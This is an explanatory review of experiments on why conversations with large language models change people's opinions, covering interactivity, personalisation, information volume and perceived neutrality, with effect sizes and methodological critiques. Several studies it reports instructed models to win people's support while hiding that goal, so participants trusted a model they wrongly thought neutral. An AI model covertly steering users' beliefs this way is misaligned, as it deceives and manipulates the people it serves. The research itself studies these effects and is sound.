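# What makes LLM conversations persuasive: interactivity, personalisation, information volume and perceived neutrality

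## How studies measure what an LLM conversation does to beliefs

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that replies to whatever a person types. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all run on LLMs. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments in which an LLM argues one side of a question with a member of the public for a few minutes, and participants' opinions have tended to move towards that side. The questions have included government policies, election candidates and conspiracy theories.

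Researchers are less sure why LLM conversations change opinions than that they do. They discuss four explanations. The first is interactivity, meaning that the model answers what the person has just said, which a leaflet cannot do. The second is personalisation, as the model may have information about the person and tailor its case to them. The third is information volume, as the model can produce facts, or things that look like facts, far faster than a human can type them. The fourth is perceived neutrality, as people may think the model does not take sides. Most of the evidence for each comes from one kind of experiment.

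### A standard experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *Science*) is the largest example. It recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. New participants had to write a few coherent sentences about what they would change in the world before they could continue. The study then randomly assigned each person one political proposal, such as that the UK should reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing became more expensive.

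The person rated the proposal on three scales from 0 to 100: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second score so that 100 always meant full agreement with the proposal. The person also wrote down the reasons for their view.

Most people then talked to an LLM that had been instructed to win their support for the proposal, or to strengthen that support if they already agreed, without revealing this goal. They had to stay for two turns (a turn is one message from the person and one reply) and could continue for up to ten. Anyone who left after the second turn still received the full fee, but the conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. A smaller control group mostly chatted with an LLM about something non-political, such as dogs, office work or iPhones. Afterwards everyone answered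 the same three questions again and explained any change, and the researchers told them what the experiment had been about.

Hackenburg and colleagues repeated this across three studies between December 2024 and May 2025, with 19 LLMs and 707 proposals. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. In their July 2025 preprint, they call all 76,977 "participants", but many people took part more than once. This doesn't undermine comparisons between randomly drawn groups, but the sample is considerably less varied than one of 76,977 different people would be.

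### What the control group is for

Suppose, in an invented example, that two groups rate the net-zero proposal before and after their conversations:

| Group | Average before | Average after | Pre-post change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued with the persuading model | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Chatted about dogs | 50 | 53 | +3 |

The pre-post change in the first group is 12 points. It would be wrong to credit the model with all of them, because people who heard no argument at all also moved by 3. Perhaps writing out their reasons made them warm to the idea, or perhaps they used the scale a little differently the second time. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups afterwards:

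persuasive effect = average after persuasion − average in the control group = 62 − 53 = 9 points

Random assignment gives the two groups nearly the same average rating at the start, which justifies this simple subtraction. Hackenburg and colleagues also adjust for each person's first rating, which corrects for small initial differences and makes the estimate more precise.

Some experiments have no group that goes without the persuasive conversation, even where the word "control" appears. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had Americans who held an economic misconception talk to ChatGPT for three rounds. Some first read a message about political bias in the model. The control group saw a blank screen instead, then had the same persuasive conversation as everyone else. Agreement with the misconception in that group fell by 1.20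 points on a scale from 0 to 4. This pre-post change probably overstates the model's effect somewhat, because the researchers picked people who agreed at least moderately with a false statement, and some people who give a high answer once will give a lower one the next time without hearing any argument. The comparison between those who read about bias and those who did not avoids this problem, since the same drift affects both groups.

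Control groups also differ in which influences they subtract from the measured effect. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), the control group talked to a chatbot about travel. This controls for the experience of using a chatbot, which might itself have taught participants something relevant, since half of the topics concerned dealings between people and AI chatbots. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations about feminism, control participants instead recorded a short statement of their own views without any AI, so any change in their views came from thinking the matter over. A control chat about dogs subtracts less of that reflection from the persuasive effect, though in the UK study both groups had at least written down their reasons. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models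 with what a campaigner would otherwise use, ordinary campaign advertisements, and found the models more persuasive. This is a harder test than a comparison with a conversation about pets.

Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay to the end. If people annoyed by the model closed the browser, those who remained would look more persuaded than the whole group was. In the UK study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and the rates differed somewhat between groups. In the third study, 2.0% of the control group left no final rating, compared with 4.5% of those who talked to Grok-3. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reran their analyses assuming that every dropout had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

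One rating before a conversation and one after also can't show which moment changed the belief, as *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) points out. It proposes measuring belief at every turn instead. But people who have already given a number may stick to it. To limit this effect, *The AI's Poker Face* asked only one question about feminism and placed two unrelated questions beside it as a distraction.

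Participants usually give their last rating minutes after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their first study a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remained.

### Points, standard deviations and percentages

Most of these experiments report effects in percentage points (pp), meaning points on the 0–100 scale. An effect of 9 pp is an average shift of nine points, not a finding that 9% of people changed sides. It could arise because everyone moved nine points, or because one person in ten moved ninety and the rest did not move.

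To compare shifts on different scales, researchers often divide each shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, attitudes on a 0–100 scale had a standard deviation of 25 to 26 points before treatment, so a shift of 9 pp is about 0.35 standard deviations. The same shift gives a larger standardised effect when the people in the sample have more similar attitudes. The fall of 1.20 that DiGiuseppe and Robison measured covers 30% of their scale, and they report it as 83.6% of a standard deviation. If the standard deviation had been 25 or 26 points on a 0–100 scale, the same fall would have been nearly 1.2 standard deviations.

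Percentage increases in an effect need the most care, because they can sound much larger than the same increases in percentage points (pp). If one version of a chatbot moves opinion by 8 pp and another by 10 pp, the second is 2 pp more persuasive, which is also 25% more persuasive. In the abstract of the UK study, the 27% increase for the best instructions given to a model is a rise from 8.34 to 10.60 pp.

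Reductions are calculated the same way. After the strongest message about bias, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 instead of 1.20, a reduction of 0.34, or 28%. DiGiuseppe and Robison put the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit their data, at 16% to 40%. Because 1.20 is a pre-post change, it may include some change that would have happened without any conversation. If that accounted for 0.20 of the fall, the true effect would be 1.00, and the message would have reduced it by 34%.

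### Four features of a conversation

Interactivity means that the model answers what the person has just said. For example, when someone writes that they would accept net zero if it did not raise their heating bill, the model's next reply deals with heating bills.

Personalisation means giving the model information about the person so that it can tailor its case. For example, researchers might tell the model that it is talking to a retired Conservative voter who worries about the cost of living, and the model might open with the benefits of home insulation for pensioners. In half of the persuasive conversations in the UK study, the model received the person's first rating and written reasons, and in some versions demographic and political details as well. The model could still adapt to the person in the other half, since anybody could mention their pension and get an answer about it. Such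 experiments therefore measure what the extra information adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person.

Information volume is the amount of factual material the model supplies. A single reply might include the share of British electricity that comes from wind, the fall in the price of solar panels and the result of a named study on air pollution.

Unlike the other three factors, perceived neutrality lies with the person. It is their belief that the model has no political side and no aim of its own in the conversation. For example, a participant might write that they would rather hear from a computer than from a politician because a computer has nothing to gain. In the UK study, that participant would have been mistaken, given the model's instructions.

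Studies usually measure information volume by counting claims. Hackenburg and colleagues define "information density" as the number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in a conversation, rather than the number of claims per word, as the term would ordinarily mean. A conversation with 20 claims in 2,000 words of AI text therefore has twice the "information density" of one with 10 claims in 300 words, even though the second has more than three times as many claims per word. Longer replies and extra turns raise the measure, as does a more factual style. A false statistic also adds as much to the count as a correct one.

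Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the claims in 668,823 AI messages, and it found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 of the messages by hand, and their counts agreed well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87, out of a maximum of 1).

### Randomised and correlational evidence

Researchers can test whether one of these features matters in two ways. They can randomly assign people to a conversation with or without the feature, so that any difference in opinion beyond chance is due to the assignment. Or they can let the feature vary naturally and check whether conversations with more of it were more persuasive.

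The second kind of evidence is weaker because participants shape their own conversations. Suppose a curious participant asks six questions, receives 25 factual claims and moves 15 points, while a bored one types "ok" twice, receives four claims and does not move. Persuasion rises with the number of claims, but curiosity could explain both, and the curious participant might have moved as far after five good claims. Facts can also seem useless when they are not, if stubborn people argue back and so receive most of the facts.

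Perceived neutrality raises the same problem, because people who consider an LLM impartial may also be keener on technology or less attached to a party, and either could make them easier to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison make this objection to an earlier study that only measured beliefs about neutrality. They instead assigned messages about bias at random, then confirmed that people who had read them were more likely to think ChatGPT leaned towards the other party.

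Much of the evidence on information volume is only partly experimental. The UK study gave the model one of eight sets of instructions at random, but it did not assign the number of claims in a conversation. One set told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, another to tell stories, and another to begin by drawing out the person's own views. The researchers then compared the average claim count under each set with the average opinion afterwards. Random assignment spread curious and stubborn people evenly across the sets, which makes this a clear improvement on comparing individual conversations. But the instructions changed more than the claim count. The factual set also told the model to cite specific studies and experts, anticipate misconceptions, and build a logical case rather than an emotional one, and any of these might persuade by itself.

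A tighter test would vary the amount of material while keeping the style the same. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) came closer by randomly assigning some people to an AI that had to write replies of human length at human speed. But even that limit changes several things at once, because a model that writes less also has less room to explain a point or answer an objection.

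## Interactivity: conversation compared with a fixed message

The simplest way to test interactivity is to let some people talk to the model and give others a fixed text to read. Hackenburg and colleagues did this twice in their UK research. Some participants read a 200-word argument for their assigned proposal, written by GPT-4o in the first study and by GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, in the third.

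The GPT-4o message had a persuasive effect of 6.1 pp, and a conversation with the same model added 2.94 pp. The GPT-4.5 message had an effect of 6.9 pp, and conversation added 3.60 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues describe these gains as 41% and 52%. The 52% is correct, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, and a 41% gain would require the message's effect to be about 7.2 pp. Whether the GPT-4o gain was 41% or 48%, a message that takes less than a minute to read had roughly two thirds of the effect of a nine-minute conversation.

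The GPT-4.5 comparison leaves out conversations that used a reward model to select the reply predicted to be most persuasive from several candidates. The static messages were produced without a reward model, so including those conversations would have given conversation an unfair advantage.

### An American study that found no advantage

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, expected conversation to win and found that it didn't. They ran two experiments in May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their own political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against whichever side the person started on. Each experiment had six arms of about 310 people:

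- a single generic message
- a single message that GPT-4 tailored to the person's demographics and views
- a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the model asks questions so that people find their own reasons to change, with instructions not to introduce new arguments
- two control arms, a message about board games and a conversation about them

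The researchers predicted that the four persuasive arms would rank in that order, with the generic message weakest. Instead, the two messages and the direct conversation had similar effects, of about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it had no clear effect on immigration.

Different arguments probably don't explain this. When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise each person's text in one sentence, the summaries from different arms overlapped heavily. GPT-4 received the person's background details in both kinds of conversation but not for the generic message. If that had any effect, it should have helped conversation.

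Sample size is a more promising explanation, although the researchers calculated that they could detect differences between arms of about 1.5 to 2 pp, so they would probably have noticed a gain of 3 pp, as in the UK. But all their effects were smaller than the UK ones. If conversation adds about half of a message's effect, it would add only 1.2 to 2 pp to an effect of 2.5 to 4 pp, which is around the limit of what they could detect. The two studies therefore hardly conflict if conversation adds a fixed proportion rather than a fixed number of points.

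The choice of issues may explain why the American effects were small. Argyle and colleagues picked immigration and classroom politics because these issues divide Americans, whereas the first ten UK proposals had moderate public support. The American model also always argued against the person's own view, while the UK model sometimes talked to people who already agreed with it. Finally, the American questions matched the model's arguments less closely. UK participants rated the exact proposal that the model had defended. On immigration, the Americans answered questions about border spending, the number of immigrants and business visas, and a person could accept a good argument for immigration without wanting to spend less on the border. All three differences would shrink the effect of a fixed message as well as that of a conversation.

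The number of turns was nearly the same, six against an average of seven, but the durations differed. The American treatments lasted from a few seconds to a few minutes, and Argyle and colleagues note that longer conversations might give different results. They also told GPT-4 to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other, which may have made its replies less substantive.

The difference in models is a less convincing explanation. GPT-4 is older than the two models in the UK comparison, but it can persuade people in conversation. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), GPT-4 argued with Americans about conspiracy theories they believed, and their average belief in them fell by 10.9 points out of 100.

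Hackenburg and colleagues call their finding conclusive. That seems fair for nine minutes of conversation compared with a 200-word message, because the gain appeared with two models and in a far larger sample. But the American result is a reason to doubt that every six-message exchange will have the same advantage.

### Fact sheets and tailored messages

The size of conversation's advantage also depends on what the comparison group reads. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) compared conversation with a list of facts in the days after two shootings, when conspiracy theories were only beginning to form.

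Their first experiment followed the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. It had 789 American participants, and the main analysis covers 472 who held a conspiratorial view of the event. Half of the participants were assigned to have at least five rounds of conversation with Google's Gemini, which tried to talk them out of that view. A quarter read 15 fact-checked points with citations to news organisations such as AP and Fox News. The remaining quarter debated with Gemini whether cats or dogs make better companions.

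Participants rated their belief in a summary of their own theory on a scale from 0 to 100. After the conversation about the shooting, belief was 6.95 points lower than in the group that discussed pets (0.38 standard deviations, the better-known figure) and 5.60 points lower than in the group that read the facts (0.32 standard deviations).

The second experiment followed the assassination of Charlie Kirk, an American political activist, in September 2025. Among 1,042 believers, conversation lowered belief by 7.48 points compared with the pet chat (d = 0.37) and by 6.48 compared with a new list of 15 facts (d = 0.35). Subtracting the second figure from the first gives the effect of the list compared with the pet chat, which was only about 1.0 point here and 1.4 in the first experiment.

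More people dropped out of the conversations than the fact-sheet groups. In the experiment after the Trump shooting, 32 people dropped out of the conversation group and none dropped out of the fact-sheet group. When Costello, Rabb and colleagues counted dropouts as people who had not changed their minds, conversation was still more effective than the fact sheet. Under worst-case assumptions about who had left, this advantage was no longer distinguishable from zero in the Trump experiment, but it remained in the Kirk experiment. Conversation had no clear advantage over the fact sheet in raising trust in the official explanation in either experiment. It is also unknown whether conversation's advantage over the fact sheet lasts, because the follow-up analyses combined people who had read the fact sheet with people who had discussed pets.

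A list of facts is a weak comparison for a conversation, for reasons that have little to do with interactivity. If someone believes that the police deliberately left a roof unguarded, the list's 15 points may not address that, while Gemini can address it directly. Gemini could also ask questions and give reasons to wait for reliable information, neither of which a list of facts contains. It relied more on these, and less on evidence, than in conversations about older conspiracy theories, because so little was known about the Trump gunman.

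*Just the Facts* has a much fairer comparison between a conversation and a single message. In its second experiment, 903 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-5.2, some received a single message about it from GPT-5.2, and a control group discussed an unrelated topic. Average belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 in the control group.

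Costello, Pennycook and Rand estimate that the message kept 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The range just includes 100%, so the conversation may have added nothing. Dropout was again higher in the conversation, at 5.1% compared with 0.8% for the message. Counting the dropouts as unchanged raises the estimate from 79% to 82%.

The effects below are all relative to a control group, in points on a 0–100 scale:

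| What the readers received | Effect of the text | Effect of the conversation | Text as a share of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200-word argument by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 9.0 | 67% |
| 200-word argument by GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 15 facts about the Trump shooting | 1.4 | 7.0 | 19% |
| 15 facts about the Kirk assassination | 1.0 | 7.5 | 13% |
| One message about the person's own conspiracy theory | 10.3 | 13.1 | 79% |

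The gap in persuasive effect between conversation and a fixed message is widest when the message makes no argument and narrowest when it addresses the person's own reasons. These experiments differ in topic, model and length, so the pattern is only suggestive. It fits the idea that much of the apparent effect of conversation comes from relevant arguments, which a fixed message can also contain.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an essay, a chatbot and a text-based game that used the same five arguments and supporting facts about recycling or public transport. Afterwards, 11 of the 14 people in the chatbot group (79%) said the topic had become more important to them, compared with 4 of the 14 who read the essay (29%). But only 4 people in each of these groups said they were more likely to act. The groups were small, and participants judged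 their own change afterwards, which is less reliable than rating the topic before and after.

### A meta-analysis of seven studies

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies, the only ones that met its criteria, with 17,422 participants in total. When format was tested alone, the difference in persuasiveness between one-shot messages and interactive formats was small and well within chance (p = .525). When the analysis also accounted for the language model and the subject matter, one-shot messages were much less persuasive, by 0.49 standard deviations.

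Hölbling and colleagues warn that the second result is fragile. Their combined analysis fits six parameters to only 12 estimates, so an apparent pattern could easily be noise. The effect of format is also hard to separate from the effect of the model, because every estimate for Claude came from a conversation and every estimate for GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 came from a one-shot message. Only GPT-4 appeared in both formats, but its messages were about health and its conversations were about politics.

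Even with more studies, this analysis could not measure whether conversation is more persuasive than a fixed message, because each estimate is the difference between an LLM and a human persuader working in the same format. If the two were equally persuasive and conversation doubled the persuasiveness of both, the difference between them would still be zero, and the meta-analysis would show no benefit from conversation.

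### What a conversation adds

Someone who has a seven-turn conversation instead of reading 200 words gets more text and spends more time on the topic. They also get answers to their own objections, and they have to write replies, which makes it harder to skim. The UK comparison changes exposure, answers to objections and writing replies all at once, so its gain of about 3 percentage points reflects their combined effect. A campaigner choosing between a chatbot and a leaflet may not care which of them caused the gain, but explaining why LLM conversations persuade requires measuring their effects separately.

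In the first experiment in *Just the Facts*, the model wrote an average of 1,226 words per conversation, about six times as many as in the UK static message. Some participants instead talked to a model instructed to be as brief as possible, which wrote 588 words. Their belief fell by 13.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary conversation, so there was no sign that writing less weakened the effect. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the ordinary conversation's effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested the role of text volume more stringently by limiting length and speed.

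People usually call conversation persuasive because it can answer objections, whereas a fixed text can address only those its writer expected. The single message in *Just the Facts* already addressed the reasons people had given beforehand, so only the conversation could answer what they said next. The conversation's gain over that message was 2.8 points, some of which may have come from the extra text or the effort of writing. Unless one of these reduced persuasion, answering new objections added at most 2.8 points in this experiment, subject to the uncertainty in the estimate.

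Responding to people also seems to do little to persuade them when the model offers no evidence or arguments. The motivational interview was highly responsive but was often the weakest treatment in the American study. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by only 3.8 points when the model conversed without using evidence or reasoned argument.

The role of attention is the hardest to judge. Argyle and colleagues designed their conversations around the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a psychological theory according to which people who think hard about a message change their minds more, and more lastingly, if its arguments are good. Having to reply should make people think harder. It also lets them think of objections, although they may argue back less with an AI than with a person. In the experiment by Alavi and colleagues, the game required a response at every step and contained the same facts as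 the chatbot, but only 14% of players said the topic had become more important to them. This is weak evidence at most, because there were so few players, but it suggests that keeping people busy is not enough.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* sorted 84 people into two groups by how their belief moved over four turns with GPT-5. One group of 44 barely moved. The other 40 shifted a lot early on and then drifted part of the way back. If most of the movement comes early, before the model has had many objections to answer, it makes sense that a single good message can produce most of the effect. But everyone in the experiment continued past the first message, so it can't show how much the later turns contributed. Those turns may have kept some people from drifting back further.

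### A comparison that would separate them

An experiment could add the parts of a conversation one at a time:

| Group | Amount of AI text | Person writes replies | AI answers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short message | 200 words | No | No |
| Long text | As in a conversation | No | No |
| Long text with comments | As in a conversation | Yes | No |
| Conversation | As in a conversation | Yes | Yes |

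If the long text is a specially written essay, it might be better or worse than what the model writes in conversation. One solution is to give each reader the AI's side of someone else's conversation about the same proposal, in the same instalments and at the same pace. The reader then spends the same amount of time on the same kind of material, but it answers another person's objections. People in the third group would write a comment after each instalment and receive the next one regardless of what they had written.

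Comparing each group with the one above it shows how much extra text and time contribute, then writing, then relevant answers. The last comparison would still be imperfect, because replies that ignore what a person has just written are annoying, and that annoyance could make the real conversation seem more persuasive than it is. Telling people in advance that nobody will answer their comments would reduce this problem.

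*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how LLMs affect people's values, used part of such a design. Its comparison group read an AI-written passage under the same "AI assistant" header and in the same message format as the conversation group, but had no box to type in. This keeps the apparent source and the look of the page constant, which a plain leaflet would not. However, the comparison group neither wrote messages nor received answers to them, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

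The main obstacle is sample size. If the UK gain of about 3 percentage points splits evenly into three parts, each part is about 1 point. With about 350 people per group, *Just the Facts* could reliably detect a difference of 4.6 points between its message and its conversation. The required sample grows with the square of the precision, so detecting a 1-point difference under the same conditions would take about 21 times as many people, or 7,400 per group. Four groups would need nearly 30,000 people, slightly more than the 27,605 responses in the second of the three UK studies.

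## Personalisation: using what the model knows about the person

In *Just the Facts*, a single message about the reader's own conspiracy theory had most of the effect of a conversation. Addressing the reader's own theory is one of three different techniques that researchers call personalisation, and a result for one is weak evidence about the others.

Profile targeting means choosing arguments to suit a person's age, party or personality. For example, a model might defend wind turbines to a farmer by mentioning the rent they bring in. Answering stated reasons means replying to the reasons a person gives, whoever they are, so someone who objects that turbines kill birds gets an answer about birds. Adapting the manner means changing how an argument is delivered but not the argument itself, for example by making the model warmer or by explaining turbines to a nurse with an analogy from a hospital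 ward.

### What advance information added in the UK study

Hackenburg and colleagues gave models both stated reasons and profile data, using three methods:

- In the first study, they added the person's initial rating and written reasons to the model's instructions.
- In the second study, they fine-tuned models (trained them further) on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This covered the rating, the reasons and nine other items: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to the person.
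- In the second and third studies, they trained a reward model on a similar mixture, then decided at random whether it would see the person's details when choosing replies.

Across all three methods, personal information raised the persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any study. The average version of the AI had a persuasive effect of 9.4 points, so the gain was about a twentieth of that. The gain is probably real, but too small for a study of ordinary size to detect.

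The 0.43 pp figure measures only the benefit of having information about people in advance. It does not measure the full value of tailoring, because a model without that information could still respond to whatever people told it.

These results also depend on how well the models used the personal information. In the first study, the researchers simply added it to the instructions. The personalised reward model could only choose from 12 or 20 candidate replies, so it could not write a better one if none of them made good use of the person's details. Another method may get more out of the same data, although three quite different attempts gave similarly small gains.

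### Targeting by profile

Much of the worry about personalised AI persuasion comes from a few experiments with models that are now several generations old. In their 2025 review, Hölbling and colleagues found only one study of LLM persuasion that explicitly implemented personalisation.

The first optimistic results came from advertising. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 and an early version of ChatGPT write messages for people with particular personalities or moral outlooks, then tested the messages on 1,788 people in seven small studies. For example, they asked for one iPhone advertisement for someone enthusiastic and extraverted and another for someone quiet and reserved. The more extraverted participants were, the more they preferred the extravert's advertisement. Openness to new experiences gave a similar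 result, but agreeableness did not.

Most participants rated how effective a message seemed, which doesn't show whether it persuaded them. In the strictest of the studies, each of 320 people saw just one iPhone advertisement and one speech about climate change. They rated messages that fitted them as more effective, but were not detectably more willing to pay for the phone or donate to the politician. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) has the same weakness. In its first study, 1,244 people rated real political advertisements from Facebook, and tended to rate those that fitted their personality as more persuasive.

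Most of the comparisons by Matz and colleagues were also between a matching message and a mismatched one. An introvert may be put off by an advertisement full of parties without liking a quiet one any more than an ordinary advertisement. Only their last study compared tailored messages with generic ones, using advertisements for Nike trainers and weekends in Rome.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, included all three kinds of message. GPT-4 wrote 200-word political arguments for 8,587 Americans. Some people read a generic argument. Others read one written for somebody with their own characteristics, using between one and nine items such as age, occupation, religion and party. A smaller group read an argument written for characteristics they did not have. A control group read nothing. The persuasive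 effects, in percentage points, were:

| Issue | Generic | Correctly targeted | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

The generic argument clearly beat correctly targeted arguments on China and NATO. On the other two issues, and on average, the difference could easily be due to chance. Arguments based on nine characteristics worked no better than those based on one.

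The NATO result also shows why the comparison group matters. Correct targeting beat wrong targeting by 4.7 pp, so a study with only those two groups would have reported a large success for personalisation, even though the generic argument did better than both.

Results with newer models are still mixed. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed Americans short appeals for cancer charities, written by people or by GPT-4.5, and let them donate a ten-cent bonus. The appeals were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, tailored to a different kind of person, or generic. In the first experiment, with 658 people, appeals tailored to the wrong person were less effective. In the second, with 642, personalised appeals were more effective. Targeting may therefore help a little with very short appeals, which have no room for arguments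 to suit every reader.

Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that a correct profile could make an argument worse because GPT-4 may have had a stereotyped idea of what particular groups believe, and written for the stereotype. The best arguments may also be the ones that appeal to most people, in which case a model that replaces them with more personal ones becomes less persuasive.

Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the advertising studies, objected in a published letter that age and party are too crude for targeting, which needs richer psychological information. Hackenburg and Margetts, in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), agreed that their result did not prove personalisation useless. But they pointed out that party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns have this information but rarely know anyone's personality scores. This is a good answer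 to worries about campaigns using voter files, but it doesn't rule out better results for a company that has years of somebody's messages.

### The 81% figure and its correction

The most quoted figure comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 900 people held short written debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another participant or GPT-4, and in half of the conditions the opponent could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

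People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human who didn't have it. Leaving out ties, this means GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human opponent about 64% of the time (1.812 / 2.812 = 64.4%).

But this comparison changes two things at once, the opponent and the data. GPT-4 without any data already had odds 21.9% higher than a human's, though that difference was well within chance. To find what the data added, one has to compare GPT-4 with GPT-4:

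1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49

The original article reported this increase of about 49% as statistically significant (P = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that the P value had been miscalculated. The correct value is 0.07, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of 2.9% to an increase of 127.6%. They now say that the comparison cannot establish an advantage for personalisation. It does not rule one out either, because the experiment was too small, with 150 debates in each of the two groups.

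*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, repeats the mistake by citing 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data. On that basis, it personalised every persuasive text in its experiment, so it could not test whether personalisation helped.

Personal data might have been more useful in these debates than in the UK study. Salvi and colleagues assigned participants a side at random, so what people typed did not necessarily reveal what they thought. GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences per stage, so it had little chance to learn about them. Yet its arguments scored much the same on measures such as length, tone and analytical style whether or not it had the data. Those measures could miss a well-chosen example, but the similarity makes a large effect of personalisation somewhat harder to believe.

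### Answering a person's own reasons

The strongest results for anything called personalisation come from conversations about conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo received this evidence, along with how strongly the person believed the theory, and argued against the theory for three rounds. A control group talked to the model about something else.

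On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, or about 20% from where people started. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months and found no sign that the effect had faded. Even if everyone who did not return had gone back to their old belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

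Costello and colleagues theorised that this worked because the model could address each person's own reasons for a belief. Of two people who think the moon landings were faked, one may point to the shadows in the photographs and the other to radiation. A standard rebuttal is likely to miss at least one of these reasons. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, because the model tailored its case in every persuasive conversation.

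In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) suggest that some earlier studies credited personalisation with the effects of something else. They cite three experiments on political persuasion by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025), in which personalisation looked like the most effective of the chatbots' strategies. When the researchers ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalised answers, they found no significant difference.

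For policies, the "something else" was probably just good arguments. Everyone in the UK study rated a specific proposal, and a strong general case for it is relevant to nearly all of them, so knowing more about the reader could add little.

The role of personalisation is harder to judge for conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, paying attention to the person achieved little without evidence. The fact sheets about the two shootings, which provided evidence alone, also achieved little. These experiments differ in many ways, but they suggest that a rebuttal needs good evidence and has to address the right claim. If so, answering the person's reasons is part of what makes the argument good, and its effect can't be separated from that of the argument's quality.

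To measure how closely a rebuttal has to fit the person, researchers could give some believers one written for someone else who holds the same theory for different reasons. If it worked nearly as well as a rebuttal written for them, the model would need only the name of the theory.

### Familiar examples and a warm tone

In their own experiment, Yazan and colleagues kept the arguments fixed and varied how the model presented them. They told 407 people in the UK about an invented city planning flood barriers. In the scenario, experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other services. Participants then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, drawing on the same prepared counterarguments for everyone.

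Half of the participants got explanations that mentioned their work, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. Separately, half got a warm assistant that greeted them, praised their questions and used emojis. The researchers measured how far participants' confidence in the experts fell on a 0–100 scale.

The plain, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence the most. Personal analogies alone made the fall about 7 points smaller, as did warmth alone. With both together, the fall was 3.6 points smaller than with the plain assistant, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither feature, alone or combined, detectably changed what people decided. With every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had at first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

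The experiment is weak evidence that familiar examples put people off. The separate losses only just reached statistical significance, and lost it once the researchers allowed for the length and readability of the answers. The analogies had made each answer about 21 words longer without adding any information about floods. The personalisation was also rather heavy-handed, as the assistant announced that it would explain things using the person's background. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that a model makes an argument more persuasive by putting it in terms familiar to its audience.

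### Reading the body

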